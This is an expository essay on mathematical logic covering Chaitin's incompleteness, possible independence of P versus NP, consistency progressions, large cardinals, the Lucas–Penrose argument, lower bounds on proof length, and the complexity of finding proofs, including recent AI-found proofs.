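Calude and Jürgensen scored each sentence by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, minus its own length. They argued that no theorem of a given theory scores above a fixed limit. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) gives a counterexample. If a sentence S scores far above the limit, then "0 = 1 implies S" scores nearly as high, yet every theory proves it. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (Grenet, 2009) had already observed that the limit applies to all grammatical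 formulas, provable or not. So if any sentence scores high enough, the claim about theorems is false, and if none does, the claim doesn't separate provable sentences from unprovable ones. Calude and Jürgensen also compared the number of theorems of each length with the number of all strings of that length, including gibberish such as ")+(=". Theorems' share of those strings could shrink toward zero as length grows even if every true sentence were provable.

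A weaker result still holds, based on a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A program can search through the proofs of ZFC until it finds a proof that some particular string has complexity above one million bits, and then print that string. This program is far shorter than a million bits, so if it ever printed a string, that string's complexity would be less than a million, and ZFC would have proved something false. So if ZFC is sound, it never proves such a statement about any string. Yet nearly all strings of two million bits have complexity above one million, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Each of these unprovable truths is a Π1 statement, since it means that no short program ever prints the string, however long it runs.

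*Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (Monroe, 2022) gives a lower bound on the proportion of sentences that are true but unprovable. The sentence "x has complexity of at least half its length" consists of x and a fixed number of extra bits, c. Such sentences make up about one in 2^c of all sentences of a given length, and for long enough x nearly all of them are true and unprovable. Their share therefore never shrinks to zero, but it may be tiny. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits, the argument guarantees only about one sentence in 2^1000. Monroe also notes that, by the same reasoning, provable truths such as "x has non-zero length" keep a positive share, which contradicts the stronger claim that nearly all true sentences are unprovable.

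No celebrated conjecture of number theory is known to be independent of ZFC, and Calude and Jürgensen conceded that the "grand examples" of independence were missing. One explanation is that mathematicians choose questions that are short, connect with things they already understand, and resemble questions they have answered before. The unprovable sentences in Chaitin's argument contain long strings of random digits, and mathematicians don't ask about the complexity of one particular two-million-bit string.

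The halting problems of small Turing machines provide a partial test of whether independence is rare only among the statements mathematicians select, because nobody chose these problems for their beauty. The proof of BB(5) covered every five-state machine, up to obvious equivalences, and needed nothing beyond ZF. This suggests that very short statements are usually not independent of ZF, whoever chooses them. Most famous conjectures are longer than a description of a five-state machine, though, and selection may matter more for them.

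Another explanation is that independent conjectures exist but nobody can recognise them. Forcing does not help with arithmetic, and nobody knows how to connect a conjecture such as Goldbach's with the consistency of a theory. The lack of known examples is therefore weaker evidence against independent conjectures than it seems. However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of old conjectures that people and machines have proved. If a large share of famous questions were independent, fewer of them should have been settled. A few of the questions that remain open could still be independent, and these are not a random sample of the questions mathematicians have asked.

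### Could P versus NP be independent?

Speculation about independence is most developed for P versus NP, perhaps because the question is partly about how hard it is to find proofs. Aaronson describes P ≠ NP as a conjecture that "all but asserts the titanic difficulty of finding its own proof".

In an early independence result, published in 1976, Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft described an oracle for which ZF, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that P equals NP. An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. P equals NP for computers with some oracles and not for computers with others. Hartmanis and Hopcroft's oracle is a program M that searches through the proofs in ZF and normally answers "no" to everything. If M finds a proof that P = NP for computers that use M, it starts to imitate an oracle that makes P and NP differ. If it finds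 a proof that they differ, it imitates one that makes them equal. Either proof would therefore be of a false statement, and ZF could also prove the opposite from M's behaviour, so ZF would be inconsistent.

This result has no bearing on whether ZF can settle the ordinary P versus NP question. Since M never finds a proof, it always answers "no", so using it as an oracle gives no extra computing power. P versus NP with this oracle therefore has the same answer as ordinary P versus NP. ZF cannot settle the oracle version because it cannot prove that M always answers "no".

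*Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory* (Oliveira, 2025) surveys research on theories much weaker than PA. In 1995 Alexander Razborov showed that a certain weak fragment of arithmetic cannot prove that some NP problem has no small circuits, a claim that implies P ≠ NP. (A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations that handles inputs of one length.) His result assumes that there are ways to generate random-looking numbers that are extremely hard to tell from truly random ones. Aaronson cautions against reading much into such results, because a closely related fragment cannot even carry out the standard counting argument that most functions need enormous circuits, an argument that humans find almost trivial.

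Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi obtained a result about Peano arithmetic (PA) in 1991, and Stuart Kurtz, Michael O'Donnell and James Royer had made a similar observation. Let PA⁺ be PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. Nobody could use PA⁺, because no computer can recognise its axioms. Aaronson explains that, apart from Gödel's method, every known technique for showing that PA cannot prove a statement also shows that PA⁺ cannot prove it. For example, Goodstein's theorem is unprovable even in PA⁺.

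If P ≠ NP were also unprovable in PA⁺, then SAT, the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true, would have circuits of at most n^(log n) parts at infinitely many input lengths n. To see why, consider the statement that at every input length n above 1,000, any circuit that solves SAT has more than n^(log n) parts. This is a Π1 statement, because for each n a computer could try all circuits of at most that size. If it were true, it would be an axiom of PA⁺, and P ≠ NP would follow, since a fast algorithm for SAT would provide circuits whose size was at most a fixed power of n. So if PA⁺ cannot prove P ≠ NP, the statement must be false, and SAT has a circuit of at most n^(log n) parts at some length above 1,000. The same argument works with any other number in place of 1,000, so there are infinitely many such lengths.

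A more careful choice of statement strengthens the conclusion by replacing the exponent log n with the inverse of the Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any number that anyone could write out in full. The easy lengths must also include enormously long unbroken stretches. Urquhart (2008), in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, concludes that proving independence with the standard techniques based on fast-growing functions would yield an algorithm for SAT that is very close to polynomial. Most experts think SAT is much harder than that. If they are right, these techniques will never show that PA cannot prove P ≠ NP. Independence of the kind that Gödel discovered remains possible, because P ≠ NP might depend on a true Π1 statement that PA cannot prove.

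Aaronson calls it possible but rather unlikely that P vs. NP is independent of ZF in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, and argues in *P ?= NP* (2017) that it is reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is both true and provable. The proof of the algebraic analogue by AI systems in November supports this view a little, because that problem had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson recalls, and so long a period without a proof might have looked like a sign of independence.

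### Adding consistency statements

When a statement is independent of the theory one is using, an obvious response is to add axioms, and some additions seem hard to object to. Anyone who believes the axioms of PA should also believe Con(PA), although PA cannot prove it. PA + Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add that too, and repeat. After all the finite stages, one can combine the theories into a single theory at stage ω, add its consistency to get stage ω + 1, and continue through the ordinals.

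In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing proved that every true Π1 statement is provable by stage ω + 1 of these progressions. This does not defeat Gödel's theorem, because the result depends on how one describes the stages. A theory needs axioms that a computer can recognise, so stage ω needs a program that lists the stages below it. Many programs can do this, and they lead to different theories at stage ω + 1.

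To prove a statement A, Turing used a program that lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on pass A's test. If a number fails, the program lists stage ω + 1 instead. The theory at stage ω would then contain the statement of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. This argument works within PA, so PA proves that if A is false, stage ω is inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, so it proves A.

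But the program lists the right stages only if A is true, so nobody could know that it describes stage ω correctly without already knowing that A is true. The proof therefore gives no new reason to believe A.

Consistency statements also have a more basic limit, because each is a Π1 statement, and even PA⁺, which includes every true Π1 statement, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added stronger axioms called reflection principles. Roughly, these state that if a theory proves of each number separately that it has some property, then every number has the property. With them, every true arithmetical statement is provable at some stage. As with Turing's theorem, this requires choosing the right descriptions of the ordinals, and no algorithm can identify all the correct ones.

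An AI system could take the unproblematic steps as easily as a person could. Ordinals such as ω·2 and ω^ω have standard descriptions that everyone accepts, and a program can add the corresponding axioms automatically. However, a program that adds axioms by a fixed rule is still a single program, so if it never proves anything false, there are true Π1 statements that it never proves.

### Large cardinals

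Set theorists usually extend ZFC with large cardinal axioms, and the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists is among the weakest. If such a cardinal exists, the sets built before that stage of the set-theoretic universe satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. A theory whose axioms can be satisfied is consistent, so ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC). Axioms for larger cardinals prove the consistency of theories with smaller ones. These axioms about enormous sets therefore have new consequences for the natural numbers, including that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine runs forever.

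Large cardinal axioms can also settle questions that don't look like disguised consistency statements. Richard Laver used I3, one of the strongest of these axioms, to prove that the Laver function has a value for every input. For decades nobody could prove this from ZFC alone. But an axiom this strong might be inconsistent. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen showed that William Reinhardt's slightly stronger proposal contradicts ZFC.

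If a consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic proves a Π1 statement, the statement is true, because the theory would also refute the statement if there were a counterexample. So a mathematician who doesn't believe that large cardinals exist can still rely on Π1 statements proved from large cardinal axioms, provided the axioms are consistent. This does not extend to Π2 statements such as Laver's, because a consistent theory can prove false Π2 statements.

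Large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that forcing can make the hypothesis true or false without destroying the large cardinals then under study, and the argument extends to the usual ones introduced later. Any axiom that settles the hypothesis must therefore be of another kind, and set theorists disagree about whether choosing one would be a discovery or a decision.

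W. Hugh Woodin has long treated the continuum hypothesis as a question with a factual answer. Around 2001 he argued that the hypothesis is false and that there is exactly one size between those of the natural numbers and the reals. He later developed a programme around the axiom "V = Ultimate L", which would make the hypothesis true. If there is a single universe of sets, this is an ordinary change of mind in response to new evidence. The forum question *Concrete examples of set theorists thinking independence proofs only determine provability* quotes Joel David Hamkins's description of this single-universe view, which holds that independence results from the weakness of our theories and is little guide to what is true.

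Hamkins holds that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. Set theorists know in great detail how to move between the two kinds of universe. Hamkins argues that if an axiom settled the hypothesis, they could never accept it as obviously true, because they have long experience of universes in which it is false. On his view, a mathematician who adopted such an axiom would be choosing which universes to study.

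The dispute matters much less for arithmetic. Aaronson suggests that we should expect a question to have a definite answer if we can phrase it in terms of a physical process we can imagine. We can phrase P versus NP as a game against an all-knowing wizard. We propose a fast algorithm for SAT, the wizard replies with a formula on which it fails, we propose another, and so on. The game goes on forever if and only if P ≠ NP. No comparable process seems to exist for the continuum hypothesis, since no computer could loop through all sets of real numbers. Hamkins has questioned whether even arithmetic has a single intended world, but few mathematicians doubt that P ≠ NP is either true or false, whatever they think about the continuum hypothesis.

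### Do minds outrun machines?

If people can see that new axioms are true, perhaps they have an ability that no machine could share. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves people have such an ability, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose that a program could establish exactly the mathematical statements that a particular person could. By Gödel's theorem, if the program is consistent, it cannot establish some true statement G. But the person can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true. So the person can establish a statement that the program cannot, which contradicts the assumption.

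The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's proof shows only that *if* the program is consistent, then G is true. The program can usually establish that too, as PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G never halts". To establish G itself, the person would have to know that the program is consistent. A program that matched a human mathematician would be so complicated that nobody could expect to see that it was consistent by inspecting it. People are unreliable judges of even much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be inconsistent.

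Penrose answered that mathematicians do make mistakes but can correct them, and that the beliefs that survive are sound. Even if this is right, a person's corrected beliefs might still be the output of some sound program, as long as the person could not both identify the program and know that it was sound. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems it can never solve. He believed the first, but did not claim that the incompleteness theorem proves it.

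Even if Lucas were right, the advantage he claims for humans would be of little use against an AI mathematician. For each program, his argument provides one specially constructed statement that a person can establish and the program cannot. The program's developers could quickly add that statement as an axiom.

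## Statements whose shortest proofs are too long

A statement that ZFC proves may still be impossible to prove in practice, because its shortest proof may have more symbols than anyone could write. Church and Turing's theorem that no algorithm decides provability implies that such statements exist. Suppose there were a computable function b such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols. An algorithm could then decide whether a statement is provable by checking every string up to that length. This contradicts the theorem, so no computable function bounds the lengths of shortest proofs. In particular, some theorems of n symbols have no proof shorter than 2ⁿ symbols, and some have none shorter than an exponential tower of n twos.

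### A proof of 10⁹⁵ symbols

The argument above gives no examples of these theorems, but logicians have found explicit ones. Let Con(T, n) be the statement "no proof in T with n symbols or fewer ends in 0 = 1". By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), which covers every n at once. But T does prove Con(T, n) for each n, because only finitely many strings have n symbols or fewer, and T can prove, one string at a time, that none is a proof of 0 = 1. The number of these strings grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.

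*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) describes proofs of Con(T, n), the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 of size n or less, whose length is only polynomial in n, for theories T that include PA and ZFC. Each proof defines truth for formulas of limited complexity, then shows that T-proofs of size 1 contain only true lines, then those of size 2, and so on up to n. Since 0 = 1 is false, it cannot be a line in any of them. T cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, so each n needs a separate proof, and the method never proves Con(T).

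Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 showed that T cannot do enormously better. Their argument is Gödel's with a limit on length:

1. Let D be the statement "D has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer".
2. If D had such a proof, T could verify it, and so prove that D is false. T would then contain a contradiction of at most m symbols, where m is a fixed power of n.
3. T is consistent, so D has no proof of n symbols or fewer.
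4. T can carry out step 2 itself, so it has a very short proof of "if Con(T, m), then D".
5. A proof of Con(T, m) much shorter than n symbols would therefore give a proof of D with fewer than n symbols, which step 3 rules out.

The shortest proof of Con(T, m) has at least about r symbols, where r is a fixed root of m. This bound alone doesn't show that any particular proof is too long to write. If r were the tenth root, the bound for m = 10¹⁰⁰ would be only ten billion symbols. Pudlák later raised the bound to m/(log m)², up to a constant factor, for proofs that may also name an object once they have shown that it exists. When m is 10¹⁰⁰, its logarithm to base 2 is about 332, so the bound is roughly 10⁹⁵ symbols. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the proof is too long to write unless the constant factor is extremely small.

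### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Con(T) states that for every x, no proof of 0 = 1 in T has x symbols or fewer. If we add Con(T) to T as an axiom, we can prove Con(T, 10¹⁰⁰) by substituting 10¹⁰⁰ for x. The only part of this proof that grows with n is the number n itself, and 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits. The proof's length is therefore a small multiple of log n, plus a fixed number of symbols for stating the axiom.

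Adding Con(T) as an axiom can shorten proofs much more than this. Let n be a tower of k twos, which a short formula can define. Any proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, while T + Con(T) can prove it in about log k symbols. Any other computable function can replace the tower if T can prove that the function has a value for every input.

Gödel published the general theorem in 1936, for systems that allow sets of numbers, sets of such sets and so on. Its modern form covers any consistent theory T that includes Robinson arithmetic. If one adds to T a statement that T can't prove, such as Con(T), then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of some length s in the enlarged theory but no proof in T of length f(s) or less.

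If a theory T includes Robinson arithmetic and cannot prove a statement A, then no computable function f limits how much adding A as an axiom can shorten the proofs of T's theorems. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a very short proof of this in 1971. Suppose such an f existed. If T plus "not A" proves a statement B, then T proves "A or B". With A as an axiom, "A or B" follows in a couple of lines, so by assumption T has a proof of "A or B" below a length that we can calculate. We could therefore find out whether T plus "not A" proves B by checking every string up to that length. But T plus "not A" is a consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, and no algorithm decides what such a theory proves.

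The new axiom is sometimes unnecessary. T can prove, again in about log n symbols, that it contains *some* proof of Con(T, n). If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T, n). If T is consistent, checking all the strings would succeed and give a proof. Anyone who trusts T can therefore accept Con(T, n) without seeing the 10⁹⁵-symbol proof.

### Kruskal's theorem and TREE(3)

Logicians invented finite consistency statements to study proofs, but Friedman found statements about trees that behave the same way. A tree here has a root with branches going up from it, and every vertex has a label. One tree embeds in another if we can match its vertices to vertices of the other with the same labels, so that the point where two branches split in the first tree matches the point where the corresponding branches split in the second. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in every infinite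 sequence of finite trees with labels from a finite set, some tree embeds in a later one.

In Friedman's finite version, the first tree has at most one vertex, the second at most two, and so on. TREE(k) is the length of the longest such sequence that uses k labels and in which no tree embeds in a later one. TREE(1) is 1, because a single vertex embeds in everything. With the labels red and green, we can have a red vertex, then two joined green vertices, then one green vertex, after which every possible tree contains an earlier one. So TREE(2) is 3. (Friedman wrote 2, apparently a slip.)

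TREE(3) is finite too, but Friedman (2006), in *273:Sigma01/optimal/size*, showed that the theory ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, which is far stronger than PA, cannot prove this in fewer than 2^[1000] symbols, where 2^[1000] is a tower of a thousand twos. He proved that if the theory can show in at most 2^[1000] symbols that a program halts, then the program halts in fewer than TREE(3) steps. A program that computes TREE(3) by trying all the sequences takes more steps than that, so the theory has no proof of that length that it halts. Friedman (2006), in *a very exciting claim 1*, offered an earlier result of the same kind, using six labels, to mathematicians who doubted that anyone could know that every proof of a certain sort must be grotesquely long.

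In ZFC the proof is short. If the sequences could be arbitrarily long, there would be an infinite one, because each position has only finitely many possible trees, but Kruskal's theorem rules out an infinite sequence. Friedman (2006) estimates in *271:Clarification of Smith Article* that even a theory only somewhat stronger than ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI needs at most about a trillion symbols. As with Goodstein's theorem, the difficulty arises only when we are restricted to the weaker axioms.

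### Arithmetic with addition only

The axioms of Presburger arithmetic settle every statement about addition alone, but the time needed to decide these statements has a lower bound that a stronger theory cannot remove. *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Fischer and Rabin, 1974) proves that for some constant c > 0 and every large enough n, any decision procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. For the real numbers with addition, the bound is 2^(cn). This bound still holds when multiplication is included, because the larger language contains every sentence about addition.

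The same bounds apply to proofs, because Fischer and Rabin's result also covers procedures that guess. Such a procedure can guess a proof of a sentence or of its negation and then check it. If every true sentence had a short proof, this would be faster than the bounds allow. The argument works for any consistent system that settles all these sentences and whose proofs a computer can check quickly, including ZFC, Lean's theory and ZFC with large cardinals. A new axiom may shorten the proof of a particular sentence, but other sentences will still need enormous proofs in every such system.

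These sentences are hard because they can describe very long computations. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, show how a fairly short formula can express "x × y = z, and y is at most 2^(2^n)" using only addition. Any such y can be written as ab + c, where a, b and c are each at most 2^(2^(n−1)), so the formula for n can use the formula for n − 1. It needs that formula several times, but a standard trick rewrites it so that the smaller formula appears only once, which keeps the length from growing exponentially with n. With this multiplication formula, a short sentence can describe a computation of doubly exponential length, and in general no way of finding the result is much faster than running the computation.

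The theorem gives an asymptotic bound for the worst case. If c were 1/100, the bound would be 4 steps at n = 100 and more than 10³⁰⁸ at n = 1,000. Software-checking programs routinely solve Presburger problems because programmers' questions about loops and array indices seldom encode long computations.

### Pigeons and holes

Propositional logic has only true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Any valid formula with n variables can be proved by checking all 2ⁿ assignments. Nobody knows whether some proof system always does much better. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that NP = coNP exactly if some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every valid formula. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, so a proof that every system needs long proofs for some formulas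 would also prove P ≠ NP. Researchers have therefore started with weak systems.

The standard test case is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes without sharing. Resolution, the proof system behind most programs that solve logical formulas, proves this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that the pigeons fit. Each line of the proof is a list of alternatives, such as "a or not b or c", where each letter stands for a statement of the form "pigeon i is in hole j". The only rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of lines in the shortest such proof grows exponentially with n.

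People find the pigeonhole principle obvious, and Cook and Reckhow had already found a short proof of it in a stronger system. The proof starts with n + 1 pigeons in n holes and removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. Now n pigeons occupy n − 1 holes, and the step repeats until two pigeons share one hole. The proof defines q(i, j), meaning that pigeon i is now in hole j, as "p(i, j), or both p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)". With 100 holes, it needs 333,300 such definitions. Without them it would be far too long to write out, because each q contains three variables from the previous round, so a formula from the last round would contain 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, occurrences of the original variables.

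A Frege system is a Hilbert-style proof system whose lines can be any formulas, but it does not allow such abbreviations. For some years it seemed that the pigeonhole principle might need exponentially long Frege proofs. In 1987 Samuel Buss found Frege proofs of polynomial length, using formulas that count in binary to compare the number of pigeons with the number of occupied holes. Resolution cannot count efficiently because its lines are only lists of alternatives.

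Nobody has shown that any valid formulas need Frege proofs of more than polynomial length. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (September 2026) still lists proving such a lower bound as a major open problem. One difficulty is a lack of candidates, since the standard hard formulas, including the pigeonhole formulas, have short proofs in strong systems. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) therefore develops a method that does not rely on these formulas, but the method covers only Frege proofs whose lines have bounded size and can each be used only once.

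Researchers also lack methods for proving that proofs must be long. They have usually obtained lower bounds for proofs by adapting lower bounds for circuits. One technique sets some variables at random, which simplifies a circuit and leaves a proof valid. It works for Frege systems whose formulas have limited nesting. Circuits with gates that count modulo a prime number require a different technique, approximation by polynomials, which nobody has transferred to proofs in more than thirty years. According to *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026), Braun used AI assistance to prove the first exponential lower bound for a version of resolution whose alternatives can include statements like "an odd number of x, y and z are true". The general problem for proofs with counting gates is still open.

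### How lemmas and definitions shorten proofs

Lemmas can shorten a proof as much as definitions shortened the proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose we know P(0), and that P(x) implies P(x + 1) for every x, but we have no induction axiom. Proving P(10¹⁰⁰) one number at a time takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps. But we can use the second assumption twice to prove the lemma that P(x) implies P(x + 2) for every x. Using that lemma twice shows that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and after 332 such lemmas we can jump by 2³³². Combining jumps whose sizes add up to 10¹⁰⁰ then proves P(10¹⁰⁰) in several hundred steps overall.

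We can also shorten the list of lemmas. Let Q(y) mean "for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2^y)". We know Q(0), and a single use of the doubling argument proves that Q(y) implies Q(y + 1) for every y. So Q satisfies the same two assumptions as P, and we can repeat the argument with Q in place of P. Each repetition adds another exponential, so k layers of definitions let us prove P(n) where n is a tower of about k twos.

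Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that one can rewrite any proof in pure logic without lemmas. Pudlák shows that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the resulting growth in length. The bounds for Con(T, n) and Presburger arithmetic hold even for proofs that use the best possible lemmas.

A change of vocabulary or axioms can shorten proofs even when it makes no new statement provable. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets, and it proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC. When N is a tower of n twos, Gödel–Bernays has a proof of Con(ZFC, N) whose length is at most proportional to n², while any proof in ZFC has length at least a fixed root of N. Pakhomov and Daoud found a large gap between two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, one that uses induction and one that has a separate axiom for each prime p, listing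 the remainders that a number can leave on division by p. Induction gives a short proof that one can divide with remainder by every number up to 2^(2^n). The other set needs the axiom for some prime close to that limit, and writing out this axiom alone takes more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols.

Finding the right concepts is therefore a large part of finding a proof short enough to write down. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an AI mathematician could judge its own new theorems and definitions by how much they compress other proofs.

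### The largest proofs so far

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof is almost 200 terabytes long, though they also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which a computer can reconstruct it. Dean and Naibo use the proof as an example of brute-force search.

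The AI proofs of November 2026 are much smaller. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge's attempt to turn the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis into readable prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to figures reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng, Anthropic and OpenAI needed far less for VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

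| Result | Computer proof | Version in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | about 200 terabytes | none of the case analysis |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | 17.4 million lines of Lean | over 250,000 pages, abandoned |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | 73,000 lines of Lean | 70 pages |
| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI) | 440,000 lines of Lean | 30 pages |

Proof length is a poor measure of a result's depth. OpenAI's paper is less than half as long as Anthropic's, but its Lean code is six times longer. Lines of Lean also don't correspond to symbols in a Hilbert-style proof, since a single line can trigger a long calculation.

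Each figure is the length of a proof somebody found, so the shortest proof may be far shorter. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed to an announcement that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo may have proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis months earlier in about 2% of the pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians are racing to simplify AI proofs. At perhaps 50 characters a line, the Lean proof has about 10⁹ characters, far fewer than 10⁹⁵.

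### Do the bounds apply to questions people ask?

Pudlák wrote in 1998 that the ideal result would show that a conjecture such as P ≠ NP has no short proof in a theory such as ZF. He called this a very distant goal, because the known bounds concerned either artificial statements or very weak systems. That description is still fair. The hard Presburger sentences encode computations of no practical interest, and Friedman's tree statements have short proofs in ZFC. Haken's bound has the most practical importance, because a program limited to resolution will fail on pigeonhole problems of modest size, however fast its hardware, but an AI mathematician can avoid this limit by using a stronger system.

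The claim that no small circuit solves a given problem on inputs of a fixed length can be written as an enormous propositional formula. Jan Krajíček and Alexander Razborov conjectured that extended Frege, the proof system that allows abbreviations, has no polynomial-length proof of any such formula when the size limit for "small" circuits grows faster than every polynomial. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) notes that Razborov has proved this for a system only a little stronger than resolution. If the conjecture is true, some weak theories of arithmetic cannot prove that SAT lacks small circuits, because their proofs would translate into short extended Frege proofs. ZFC proofs do not translate in this way, so ZFC might still have a short proof that SAT lacks small circuits.

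Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF, adding Con(ZF) as an axiom, which most mathematicians already believe, could make a proof short enough to write. Pudlák called the speed-up theorems "rather disturbing" for this reason.

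## Why finding a proof can be hard even when a short one exists

On 20 March 1956, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann and asked how quickly a machine could find proofs. Given a statement F in first-order logic, the usual logic for PA and ZFC, and a number n, a machine can discover whether F has a proof of n symbols by checking every string of that length. Gödel let φ(n) be the number of steps the best machine needs on the hardest F, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

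Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only like n or n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Church and Turing's theorem that no algorithm decides provability does not rule this out, because it concerns proofs of unlimited length.

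Gödel thought such slow growth quite possible, because some other searches have similar shortcuts. For example, to find out whether any square number leaves remainder 5 on division by 101, one could try the squares of 1 to 50. But by quadratic reciprocity, a law that Gauss proved, 5 is a square modulo 101 exactly if 101 is a square modulo 5. Since 101 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, and 1 is a square, the answer is yes. (One such square is 45² = 2,025.) For a large prime p, the law reduces the work from about p steps to about log p.

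### Proofs of at most n symbols

Gödel's question became a standard one after Stephen Cook introduced NP-completeness in 1971. In its modern form, the input is a statement S and a string of n marks, and the problem is to decide whether a theory T has a proof of S with at most n symbols. This problem is not only in NP but NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. To show this, it is enough to translate SAT into it:

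1. Take a logical formula F with true-or-false variables x₁ to x_k.
2. Let S be the arithmetical statement "there are numbers x₁ to x_k, each 0 or 1, that make F true".
3. If some assignment makes F true, T can prove S by naming the assignment and working out F. This takes at most m symbols, where m is a fixed power of the length of F.
4. If no assignment makes F true, T can refute S by going through all of them. A consistent T then has no proof of S at all.
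5. So F has a satisfying assignment exactly if S has a proof of at most m symbols.

The argument works for any consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check quickly.

It is easy to make statements whose short proofs are hard for others to find. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 200-digit primes to get N, and the smaller one ends in 7. The statement "the smaller prime factor of N ends in 7" can be proved briefly by giving the two factors, multiplying them and showing that each is prime. But anyone who could find this proof from N alone could factor 400-digit numbers, and no published method can do that.

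### What P = NP would give a mathematician

If P = NP, some algorithm could quickly decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. It could also find the proof one symbol at a time, because "is there a proof of at most n symbols that begins with this string?" is also an NP question. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, this would take at most about 100n questions. Lowering n until the answer changes to "no" would give the length of the shortest proof, which the same search could then find.

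Whether a polynomial-time algorithm for finding proofs would be useful depends on its exponent. If it took n² steps to look for a proof of n symbols, it could look for a proof of ten million symbols in 10¹⁴ steps, or about a day at a billion steps per second. An algorithm that took n¹⁰ steps would also show that P = NP, but it would need 10⁷⁰ steps for the same search, which would make it useless in practice.

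Even a very fast algorithm for deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols would not settle every question. If the statement is independent of ZFC, the algorithm would answer "no" for every n, and no finite number of these answers would establish independence. If the shortest proof has 10⁹⁵ symbols, it would be too long to write down. Mathematicians would also still have to choose questions and axioms, and the shortest proof of a theorem might not explain well why it is true.

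If P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding short proofs, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs every possible program in turn, giving shorter programs exponentially more time, and stops when one of them prints a valid proof. If some program finds proofs quickly, Levin's method is slower than that program by only a constant factor. However, the constant is about 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, so if the best program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many steps as that program.

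### Near-shortest proofs in resolution

Finding a proof can be hard even in a weak proof system such as resolution, and even if we accept a proof somewhat longer than the shortest. A resolution refutation of a formula derives a contradiction from it, which proves that the formula has no satisfying assignment. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find refutations whose length is at most a fixed power of the shortest length.

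Their proof turns any formula F into a formula R about refutations of F:

1. R describes a supposed refutation of F of a certain length, line by line.
2. Suppose F has a satisfying assignment. Then R has a short refutation, which goes through the supposed lines and shows that the assignment makes each of them true. The last line is a contradiction, so it cannot be true.
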